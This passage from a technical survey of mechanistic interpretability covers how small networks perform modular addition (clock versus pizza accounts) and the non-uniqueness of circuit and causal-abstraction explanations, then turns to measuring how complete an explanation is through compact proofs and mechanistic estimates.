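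Yip and colleagues also found that the clock formula fitted the network's logits better than the pizza formula, explaining 98 per cent of the variation against 86 per cent, even though the network had fixed attention and should have been a pizza. The neurons turned out to respond weakly to a second frequency, twice their main one. On an ordinary clock, doubling the frequency moves both 9 and 3 to 180°, so their average no longer falls at the centre. This second signal has a reversed sign, so it promotes the answer at 0°, which is correct, since 9 + 3 = 12. For 8 and 2, which both move to 120°, it promotes the answer at 300°, which is 10.

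The second frequency strengthens the signal where the main one is weakest, which removes much of the dependence on the difference between a and b. A network can therefore average its inputs, as in the pizza algorithm, and still produce logits like those of the clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues had noticed such extra circles, which they called "accompanying pizzas", but found that only 0.3 per cent of the finished network's answers depended on them.

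### Remainders and approximate remainders

By 2024 there were two named algorithms and a detailed account of one of them. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, looked for something that all the solutions had in common, and compared them with the *Chinese remainder theorem*. According to this theorem, if a modulus is a product of numbers without common factors, the remainders for those numbers determine the answer. Since 12 = 3 × 4, one can add 9 and 5 like this:

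- Divided by 3, they leave the remainders 0 and 2, which add up to 2. The possible answers are 2, 5, 8 and 11.
- Divided by 4, they leave 1 and 1, which also add up to 2. The possible answers are 2, 6 and 10.

Only 2 is in both lists.

A wave can pick out such a list. With frequency 4 on a twelve-hour clock, each hour takes up 120 degrees, so 2, 5, 8 and 11 all fall on the same point. Because 59 is prime, no wave puts two numbers on a 59-hour clock at exactly the same point, but some numbers still fall close together. With frequency 20, the cosines for 0, 3 and 6 are 1, 0.994 and 0.977, while those for 1 and 2 are −0.53 and −0.44. Mathematicians call an exact list a *coset*, so McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers that fall close together an *approximate coset*. On their account, each neuron is active when the answer belongs to a particular approximate coset. The last weights add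 up the evidence from several frequencies, and only the correct answer scores highly on all of them.

They proved a result about how many frequencies this takes. If a network uses m frequencies chosen at random, the correct logit will be ahead of all others by more than δm with a probability of at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For p = 59, a probability of 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right side is about 4.6, so five frequencies are enough. A modulus a hundred times larger needs only nine. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. This helps explain why Nanda and colleagues found five frequencies and why most of Yip and colleagues' networks had between three and five. There is an exception: networks with one hidden layer and no trained embedding use about half as many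 frequencies as the modulus.

McCracken and colleagues tested the account on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. In the first layer, the input to nearly every neuron, before ReLU, was close to

cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ′)

which is a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no product of the two. When they replaced the neurons with ideal waves, accuracy usually stayed the same, though deeper layers of transformers needed more complicated waves. They also tried the modulus 66, which has the factors 2, 3 and 11. The networks preferred frequencies that give exact cosets, as a comparison with the theorem would suggest.

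This account applies to more networks than the earlier ones because it is less specific. McCracken and colleagues describe it as a template that clocks and pizzas implement in different ways, so the template alone would not help anyone work out what a particular neuron adds to a logit. Nanda and colleagues already had the idea of adding waves until one answer stands out. McCracken and colleagues mainly add a reason for the small number of frequencies and a link to exact remainders. It is still unknown how many neurons each frequency needs, or why a trained embedding reduces the number of frequencies so sharply.

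### One geometry for both

The same first-layer formula raised doubts about whether the clock and the pizza were different algorithms at all. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, worked out what a whole group of such neurons can represent, depending on the phases φ and φ′:

- If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the group represents only the sum of the two points on the circle. All pairs of inputs then fall on a flat disc, as in the pizza algorithm.
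- If the phases are independent, the group keeps the positions of a and b separate. The pairs then lie on a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut.

The clock algorithm would put both 9 + 5 and 1 + 1 at the same point on the rim, at 60°. On the disc, 9 + 5 is instead at 210°, halfway between the centre and the rim, and 1 + 1 is on the rim at 30°.

The researchers trained 703 networks of each of four designs with p = 59, and found the pair of inputs that activated each neuron most. If a neuron's phases are equal, the two numbers in this pair should be equal too. They were usually equal or close in networks with fixed attention and in those with ordinary attention. By a measure of how much two distributions differ, these two designs were 0.03 apart, and each was between 0.17 and 0.20 from a design that receives the two numbers side by side and forms a torus.

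The most direct evidence came from a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined all the first-layer neurons associated with one of its frequencies and found that two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the neurons' inputs. In those two dimensions, the pairs of numbers being added formed a disc almost identical to the pizza network's. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

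This is a strong case against the clock as a description of the first layer, but the two designs still differ. With ordinary attention, some neurons also contain a term that depends only on a + b, as the clock algorithm would predict. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention as a weak extra source of such terms. One of Zhong and colleagues' two measures still separates the designs fairly well, although their values overlap.

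An older result is also hard to explain with the disc alone. When Zhong and colleagues reduced their clock network to a single circle, its accuracy did not depend on the difference between a and b, whereas the pizza network failed completely at certain differences. Something after the first step must compensate for the weak signals near the centre, and attention may help. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also re-examined Zhong and colleagues' network, not the original one with p = 113. It is reasonable to infer from the similar design that the original network forms a disc too, but they did not observe this directly.

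### Results from 2026

Smooth waves only approximate the input weights of some networks. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained MLPs with 256 ReLU neurons and p = 97, and most of their input weights followed *square waves*, which jump between a high and a low value. This may be because square waves work slightly better with ReLU. In networks that Swaroop built by hand with 256 ReLU neurons, square input waves gave 98.5 per cent accuracy and smooth ones gave 97.9 per cent. Square waves were not more accurate when the activation function squared its input instead.

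These networks receive the two numbers through separate weights, so each neuron has two input phases. The neuron's output phase equalled their sum. Yip and colleagues' doubling rule is the special case in which the input phases are equal, which is good evidence that the rule reflects something general about the task.

Swaroop also trained networks on data in which 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. They memorised the data and got only 0.4 per cent of new pairs right. Swaroop then read off each neuron's main frequency and phases and replaced its weights with ideal waves, which raised accuracy to 95.8 per cent. The failed networks therefore contained most of the algorithm, but memorisation had masked it. Swaroop chose the waves from knowledge of the algorithm but took the frequencies and phases from the network, and the same procedure did not work on random weights.

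*Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026) showed that a good fit to the logits can prove little. It used artificial logits made from the pure clock and pure pizza formulas, and each formula explained 81 per cent of the variation in the other's logits. A better test is to add the pizza formula to the clock formula and see whether the fit improves. It improved by 19 percentage points for artificial pizza logits and by at most 0.12 points for networks trained to add with p = 31, so those networks' logits had the clock's form. But since Yip and colleagues discovered the second frequency, that form is no longer evidence that the steps before the logits follow the clock.

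The method of analysis can also make a mechanism look more complicated than it is. Earlier work had found that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, without any simple pattern. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, found a simple pattern after reordering the numbers. With the modulus 11, for example, 8 is 2³ and 5 is 2⁴, so their product is 2⁷, which leaves the remainder 7. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents, and when the numbers are ordered by exponent, the network's weights show only a few frequencies. Nguyen describes the addition algorithm as "fully reverse-engineered" by Nanda and colleagues, although later work had corrected their account several times in the three years since.

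A language model may do clock arithmetic differently from a small network trained on nothing else. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights answers questions about hours, days and months by first adding the numbers in the ordinary way and then converting the result, so 9 o'clock plus five hours becomes 14 and then 2. The paper traced the addition to 28 neurons, which also use waves of several frequencies. The model uses the same addition mechanism for all three kinds of question, which makes sense because it needs ordinary addition far more often than arithmetic on any one clock.

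### Which parts survive

Most of what Nanda and colleagues measured has held up. Small networks with trained embeddings place the numbers on circles, use a few frequencies and produce logits of roughly the form cos(ω(a + b − c)). The ablations and the account of grokking depend only on these findings. The network behaves as if it turned a clock hand by a and then by b, so the image of a clock correctly describes how its outputs relate to its inputs.

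The image of a network turning two points on the rim into a third is wrong about the intermediate steps, because the first layer mostly works with sums of points inside the circle. The averaging and doubling that Zhong and colleagues described are therefore more common than they thought, and their sharp division between two algorithms does not hold. The integral is still the best explanation of how the neurons double the angle, at least in networks with fixed attention.

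The earlier tests could not easily have revealed the mistake. Removing frequencies from the logits tests the result of the computation, not the steps that led to it. The fit to individual neurons was also compatible with both accounts. ReLU bends the sum of two waves, and any smooth approximation to this bend includes a squared term. Since (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y², a formula with products will fit a neuron quite well even if the neuron only adds its inputs. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the clock was behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful, because its intermediate values did not match the network's.

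The difference matters for predicting where a network is vulnerable. Someone who imagines a clock would expect 9 + 3 to be as easy as 9 + 5, while someone who knows about the averaging would expect trouble with nearly opposite numbers and look for whatever compensates for it. When Zhong and colleagues removed an accompanying circle, which supports the nearly opposite pairs, from a pizza network still early in its training, accuracy fell from 99.7 to 97.9 per cent.

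## When several explanations fit the same network

The clock account of modular addition passed its early tests, and only closer measurements of the first layer counted against it. It is harder to choose between two explanations when they disagree about how a network works but both pass every test researchers apply. In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if the data and the assumptions of the analysis allow only one value for it. Knowing that two numbers add up to 10 doesn't identify either number, and measuring the sum more accurately wouldn't help. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if the evidence and the agreed standards single it out.

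Two explanations can differ without conflicting, since one may give more detail than the other. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call two explanations incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### Thousands of explanations for four inputs

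Méloux and colleagues trained an MLP on XOR, a logic function that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough to search exhaustively. They then tried the two usual ways of explaining a network.

One way to explain a network is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Researchers tried this on a network that computes XOR. They ran every possible sub-network by itself and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate by choosing a threshold and counting activations above it as 1 and the rest as 0. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

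The other way to explain a network is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its variables. Researchers tried two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, with 159 different ways in total to match their variables to neurons.

A second network of the same size yielded 59 circuits with 114,230 readings. Of the 56 formulas listed for XOR, four matched the network. The numbers become so large because the same neuron can be read as different logic gates, depending on the threshold. With a threshold of −0.003, one neuron in the first layer is a NAND gate, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. With a threshold of 0.321, it is a NOR gate, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 0.

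The totals therefore exaggerate the disagreement. That neuron is most active when neither input is 1, less active when one is, and least active when both are. Describing these levels doesn't require choosing between the two gates. Two of the four matching formulas are also nearly the same. "At least one input is 1, and not both" and "it is not the case that both are 1 or neither is" fit the same neurons, with the meanings of 0 and 1 exchanged. Some of the ambiguity is real, though, because the variable for "at least one" fits either of two neurons.

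Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first method. No network had just one circuit with just one interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. Large language models use the same neurons for many tasks, so they may be less ambiguous than their size suggests.

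Nobody can search a large network exhaustively. The closest Méloux and colleagues came was searching the last few layers, with three neurons each, of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 working circuits in those layers. If the earlier layers contain at least one working circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

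The algorithm-first method relies on *causal abstraction*, a precise account of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Researchers match each variable of the algorithm to a part of the network and check whether changing the variable has the same effect as changing the part.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task from research on children and animals. Someone sees two pairs of pictures and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the pictures match in both pairs or in neither. If each picture is a 0 or a 1, an algorithm for the task is:

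- B₁ is 1 if x₁ = x₂, and otherwise 0.
- B₂ is 1 if x₃ = x₄, and otherwise 0.
- The answer is 1 if B₁ = B₂, and otherwise 0.

Geiger and colleagues match this algorithm to a small network with ReLU neurons. An even smaller one repeats the distance calculation from the two-neuron network three times:

- Neurons 1 and 2 compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which add up to the distance between the first two inputs.
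- Neurons 3 and 4 do the same for x₃ and x₄.
- Neurons 5 and 6 do the same for these two distances, and the output is their sum. An output of 0 means "alike" and 1 means "not alike".

The test has four steps:

1. *Match the variables.* B₁ corresponds to neurons 1 and 2 together, and is 1 when both are zero. B₂ corresponds to neurons 3 and 4 in the same way. Neurons 5 and 6 correspond to no variable.
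2. *Choose two inputs.* Let the main input be 1, 1, 0, 0 and the donor input be 1, 0, 0, 0.
3. *Swap in the algorithm.* B₁ is 0 on the donor. Using this value in the main run, where B₂ is 1, changes the answer from 1 to 0.
4. *Swap in the network.* Neurons 1 and 2 are 1 and 0 on the donor. Using these activations in the main run makes neuron 5 equal to 1 and neuron 6 equal to 0. The output changes from 0 to 1, or from "alike" to "not alike", as the algorithm predicts.

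The share of swaps that agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. There are 16 possible inputs, so each variable has 256 combinations of main and donor input, and in this network every swap agrees.

A wrong match can fail the test. Suppose someone matches B₁ to neuron 1 alone and uses 0, 1, 0, 0 as the donor. B₁ is 0 on this donor, so the algorithm's answer again changes to 0. But neuron 1 is zero on both inputs, so the network still gives "alike" after the swap.

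Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work found no suitable groups of neurons in a network trained on this task. They found a match only after rotating the activations. Rotation keeps all the information but describes it along new axes, each a mixture of neurons. An automatic search adjusts the rotation until as many swaps as possible agree.

### When the matching can be anything

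A rotation is a simple function, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require simplicity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens if researchers may use any reversible function to describe the activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts and digital images can.
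- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the result holds because the activations still contain enough information to identify exactly which input the network received. A complicated enough matching function can use them to identify the input and compute the value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, it can set the activations so that the later layers produce the required answer. The matching function is then performing the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

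Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. On the task with two pairs, matching by rotation worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to indicate where the network held the variables. With a flexible function, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80 per cent even in networks with random weights.

Another test used sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. It could be matched perfectly to Pythia language models before any training, and less accurately to two small trained models that never learned the task. The algorithm can't be the right explanation of how these models solve the task, because they don't solve it.

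However, the matches had low accuracy when the test sentences contained names that did not appear in the sentences used to find the match. Sutter and colleagues accept that their theorem guarantees only that a perfect match exists, and that such a match may be an extreme case of overfitting to known examples.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem too. They compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who objected that loose definitions of computation are too easy to satisfy. They still say that the network implements the algorithm, because anyone with the matching function could in principle control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what happens in new cases. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces using B₁ and B₂, the child should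 also be able to compare pairs of arrows.

This reply implies that the result with new names is the important one, and it gives researchers a practical way to reject many artificial matches. It doesn't help with XOR, because XOR has only four inputs and the rival explanations already cover all of them.

### Features that change from one run to the next

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders face a similar problem before they propose any algorithm, because the features themselves may not be unique. Paulo and Belrose's comparison did not settle whether features found by only one of two autoencoders are noise or the same information in another form.

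Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Each had 16,384 features, and they differed only in their random starting points. The team counted two features as the same if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other autoencoders. Many features reappeared nearly every time, a smaller group almost never did, and few were in between.

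The unstable features were less important. They fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and their labels more often described fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. To compensate for their rarity, the team removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still did much less harm to the rebuilt activations and GPT-2's predictions.

Although the single features changed, the *subspace* they spanned was fairly stable. A subspace contains every vector that can be built from a given set of directions. Suppose one autoencoder has three features with directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ at right angles to one another, and another autoencoder has a feature with the direction

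(d₁ + d₂ + d₃)/√3

This direction has a cosine of 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 with each of the other three, so it counts as a new feature even though it lies entirely within the subspace they span. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale: the main directions of one autoencoder's unstable features also approximated the unstable features of others well.

But this subspace has, by the team's measure, about 60 per cent as many dimensions as the whole activation space. Knowing that information lies somewhere in such a large region is much less informative than having a labelled feature. Stability also doesn't guarantee that the network uses a feature, because autoencoders trained in the same way may all make the same mistake.

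*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to work with groups of coordinates. It proves that if each concept in an algorithm is matched to its own group, researchers can change the coordinates within a group in any reversible way and keep the match, provided they adjust it to reflect the change. Any change that mixes groups breaks at least one possible match.

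For example, let two coordinates, each 0 or 1, hold two concepts, and replace the first coordinate with the XOR of both. This loses no information, but to set the first concept to 0, a researcher now has to copy the second coordinate into the first instead of writing in a fixed value. Zaghw and colleagues conclude that researchers should intervene on whole groups. This fits the curve detectors, which turned out to be partial views of one larger representation, but researchers still have to find the right groups.

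### Limiting the matching

One remedy is to allow only simple matches, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues found some evidence for this. As a Pythia model with 410 million weights learned the task with names, the accuracy of linear matches rose roughly together with the model's own accuracy. The most flexible function gave a nearly perfect match throughout, even before training.

A network may store information in a form that a rotation cannot separate. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store a symbol as the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence as the vector's length. They knew of no large language model that stores an algorithm's variable non-linearly, so the problem may be small in practice. But if researchers look only for linear representations, finding them doesn't show that all representations are linear.

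Limits on how an algorithm may be matched to a network can exclude absurd matches, but they leave many reasonable ones. Méloux and colleagues matched algorithms only to plain groups of neurons, without allowing rotations, and still found 159 placements.

### Preferring better explanations

Scientists in other fields also meet theories that fit the same data, and often prefer the simpler or more general one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose that interpretability researchers do this systematically. They call the qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true *explanatory virtues*. Besides accuracy, these include:

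- *Simplicity*: the explanation has few parts or a short description.
- *Unification*: it connects results that would otherwise seem unrelated.
- *Fruitfulness*: it predicts results that its authors did not have when they proposed it.
- *Being hard to vary*: small changes to it make it fit worse or become more complicated, so nobody can easily adjust it to suit any result.

They give formulas for most of the virtues. For how well an explanation connects results, the formula is

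log (probability of all the results together / product of their separate probabilities)

Suppose that, under one explanation, two tasks rely on the same attention head, but there is a 50 per cent chance that the head is dispensable. Ablating it should then harm both tasks or neither. The probability of harming both is 0.5, while the product of the separate probabilities is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The ratio is 2, so the explanation scores log₂ 2 = 1 bit if both tasks are harmed. If each task instead had its own mechanism, with an independent 50 per cent chance of being dispensable, the ratio would be 1 and the score zero.

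Simplicity is harder to measure. Suppose one autoencoder rebuilds an activation from 20 features out of a dictionary of 1,000, and another uses 15 features out of a million. The second uses fewer features but needs more bits to name them. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and picking one out of a million takes about 20, so the first needs about 200 bits and the second about 300. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that measures of simplicity can conflict with each other, and that simplicity can conflict with accuracy. They report that judging autoencoders by description length helped researchers choose the dictionary size and avoid splitting features unnecessarily.

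In Méloux and colleagues' second network, simplicity is a reason to reject two of the four matching formulas, because those two contain extra steps. It does not help choose between the two neurons that fit "at least one". Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra component justifies dismissing a completely different explanation.

The simplest explanation may also be false. The clock explanation was simpler than the account of averaging and doubling that replaced it. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn compact solutions when they generalise, which gives researchers some reason to favour simpler explanations. But simplicity is a poor guide to exceptions that a network has memorised. Researchers can therefore use simplicity to decide which explanation to test first, but they still need to test it.

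### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Researchers might be able to tell that two networks use the same algorithm without knowing what it is. Sun and Toneva (2026) call this *interpretive equivalence* in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact, then check whether a network's internal activations are more similar to those of its own variant or the other network.

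If both networks use the same algorithm, each should win about half the time. Suppose there are 100 rounds with two comparisons each, one from each network's side, and the network's own variant is closer in 110 of the 200. The score is

1 − |110/100 − 1| = 0.9

If the variant is closer in 198 of them, the score is 0.02, which suggests different algorithms.

Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six versions by hand and made 100 variants of each. Four versions sort the numbers, and two look for duplicates by counting. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Networks with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and sorting networks compared with counting networks scored 0.01.

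They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the one about the mango, for which earlier researchers had found different circuits in the two families. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If this comparison works more widely, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one that uses the same algorithm.

But the method needs a circuit for each network before it can make variants, and Méloux and colleagues found dozens of perfect circuits in a network with six hidden neurons. Choosing a different circuit could change the variants and the score. The score also depends on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm, as the middling scores for the sorting networks illustrate. Some Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not say why. Even a correct verdict would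 not explain either network, so someone would still have to work out the algorithm in one of them.

### Keeping several explanations

The remaining option is to stop expecting a single explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation of a network might likewise be good enough if it helps people predict or control what the network does. This fits definitions of understanding that depend on practical goals.

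They mention a dispute where this mattered. Some researchers warned that a swap can activate a pathway the network does not normally use, so the resulting explanation may misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders of the method replied, in part, that its explanations still let people predict and manipulate the network. Both groups can be right because they expect different things from an explanation.

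Different purposes cannot account for all the disagreement, however, since Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose. Explanations that fit every test so far may also predict different results for untried inputs or after further training. Geiger and colleagues point out that these are often the cases people want an explanation for. An engineer who wants to change how the XOR network handles "at least one" has to know which neuron to edit, and the two placements point to different neurons. Ablating each neuron separately, and then both together, could show whether one of them computes "at least one" alone or both contribute.

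## Measuring how complete an explanation is

Ablations and swaps can show that an explanation is wrong, but they are poor at showing how much it leaves out, as the clock account of modular addition illustrates. A stricter test is whether someone with the weights and the explanation can work out how well the network performs without running it on many examples. Researchers have developed two versions of this test, one requiring a proof and the other a good estimate.

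### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one attention head and no MLP layer, and gives its answer at the last position. On average, the networks got 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs right.

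The explanation is that the head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of attention, relative to the others, by about 3.4. For the inputs 20, 17, 5 and 19, the number 20 gets about 76 per cent of the attention, 19 gets 22 per cent, 17 gets 2 per cent and 5 gets almost none, so 20 gets the highest logit.

Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into *compact proofs*. Each consists of a program that computes a number from a network's weights, and a mathematical argument that, for any network with this design, the number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. This guarantee holds even if the explanation is false, but a bad explanation leads to a low guaranteed accuracy.

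Each proof was judged by how close its guaranteed accuracy comes to the network's true accuracy and by how much computation its program needs. Doing well on only one of these measures is easy. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy but needs the most computation, while a program that always guarantees 0 per cent needs none but is useless.

| Method | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
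|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the separate paths through the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder handling of errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second method takes less computation because it only checks sequences with at most three different numbers. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position, so if the network answers 20 for (20, 17, 17, 19), (20, 5, 5, 19) and the other simple sequences made from the same numbers, it must also answer 20 for (20, 17, 5, 19). The difference grows with the length of the input. For a network that finds the largest of 20 numbers, trying every input would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. The second method guaranteed 88.4 per cent accuracy in under two minutes.

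The third method also relies on how the head distributes its attention, which depends almost entirely on the size of each number. The program can therefore replace a large table of attention scores with a simple rule and allow for the error. Among proofs of this kind, the guarantee was usually stronger for networks whose attention followed the rule more closely, which is good evidence that the guarantees measure how faithful an explanation is. Across all the proofs, however, those that used more of the explanation gave weaker guarantees because each simplification discards some detail, so a guarantee is hard to interpret without knowing how much work the proof took.

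### Small errors that add up

A proof must assume the worst case for anything the explanation does not cover. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets each unexplained part to whatever value would do the most harm.

Suppose two parts of a network contribute to the correct answer's lead over the others. They contribute 10 and 0 when the last number is even, and 0 and 10 when it is odd, so the lead is always 10. A program that calculates the worst case of each part separately gets 0 for both and can't guarantee any lead, because it combines two cases that never occur together. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by taking the portion of the second part's contribution that comes from the shared input and adding it to the first part's before calculating the worst cases. In the example, this gives the full lead of 10. In the networks they tested, it raised the average guarantee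 from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

They had no such remedy for errors without a pattern. The table of attention scores is the product of four smaller tables of weights. Replacing the whole product with a simple rule causes only a small error. But when they simplified each of the four tables separately, the worst possible combination of the errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

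For example, a hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless it can show that the errors don't all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. This is a serious obstacle to using the method on large networks, which have far more steps in which errors can build up. Yip and colleagues' proof about modular addition had the same problem.

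### Two accounts of group operations

Compact proofs have helped with a disagreement between two explanations. A *group* is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the ways of reordering a row of objects. The permutation group S₅ contains the 120 ways of reordering five objects. A network trained on S₅ receives two reorderings and has to name the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Modular addition is a simpler group operation.

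In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues concluded that such networks represent each reordering as a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiply the two matrices. In 2024 Stander and colleagues studied the same task and proposed a different algorithm. They found neurons that treat sets of reorderings alike, such as all those that move the first object to third place, and argued that each neuron helps rule out a set that does not contain the answer.

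In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had described single neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. The first team did not explain how ReLU neurons could multiply matrices. The second team's account was compatible with many different weights, including some that would make a network perform badly.

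Wu and colleagues give their own explanation in terms of geometry. Reordering three objects is like moving a triangle so that its corners change places. Four objects are like the corners of a tetrahedron, and five are like five points in four dimensions that are all the same distance apart. The network has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of corners.

For example, suppose the triangle's corners have heights 1, 0 and −1 along some direction. The neuron for a pair of corners is active if the first corner is higher than the second, and its activation is the difference in height. Three neurons are therefore active: top and middle with activation 1, top and bottom with 2, and middle and bottom with 1.

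Each possible answer differs from the correct one by some reordering of the corners, and only the correct answer's reordering leaves every corner in place. If an answer's reordering moves a neuron's second corner onto its first, the neuron subtracts its activation from that answer's logit. Otherwise, it adds half its activation.

- The correct answer moves no corners, so its logit is ½ × (1 + 2 + 1) = 2.
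- An answer that swaps top and middle gets −1 + ½ × (2 + 1) = 0.5.
- An answer that swaps top and bottom gets −2 + ½ × (1 + 1) = −1.

The other three wrong answers get 0.5, −1 and −1. Nothing is subtracted from the correct answer's score because no corner is higher than itself. Other inputs only change which neuron handles which pair of corners, so the correct answer always leads by 1.5.

This makes a fast proof possible. The program builds an ideal network that follows the account exactly, and needs only one run to find the correct answer's lead. It then calculates how far the real network's logits could differ from the ideal ones. For example, if the difference could reduce a lead of 1.5 by at most 1.2, the real network must give the right answer for that input. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs that pass this test.

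Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. Their program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying all 14,400 inputs. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for most of the others. A program based on Stander and colleagues' account guaranteed 0 per cent for every network, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from Chughtai and colleagues' account either.

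Many of the networks without a good guarantee departed from the new account, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of corners. Wu and colleagues discovered this only when they tried to write the proofs. Ablation-style experiments might not have revealed it. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' experiments on a network that could not be using the proposed algorithm, the results pointed in the same direction as before.

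The new account also explains why networks trained on S₅ learn one kind of four-dimensional representation much more often than another, a pattern the proofs did not test. The common kind needs at least 25 neurons, and the rare kind needs at least 100.

A high guarantee shows that an explanation captures enough to account for the network's accuracy, but a low one, even 0 per cent, may mean only that nobody has found a good proof. Somebody also has to translate the informal explanation into a program, and Wu and colleagues accept that they may have been needlessly pessimistic when they translated the older account.

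### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, concluded from it that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that it is very hard to prove that something has no pattern. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, for instance, but a tenth is clearly the best guess unless someone finds a pattern in them. ARC wants to explain networks in the same way, by assuming that errors are unrelated until someone points out a connection. Anyone could revise these explanations later. ARC's explanation of the networks that find the largest number gave estimates much closer to their true accuracy than the proofs did.

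ARC now calls such a result a *mechanistic estimate*: an estimate of a network's performance deduced from its weights instead of measured on sampled inputs. Take the two-neuron network that computes the distance between two numbers, and suppose that both inputs come from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Their difference then follows a bell curve with a variance of 2. The average size of such a difference is

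2/√π ≈ 1.13

so this is the network's average output. Someone who sampled 100 pairs of inputs instead would typically be off by about 0.09. To halve that error, they would need four times as many samples.

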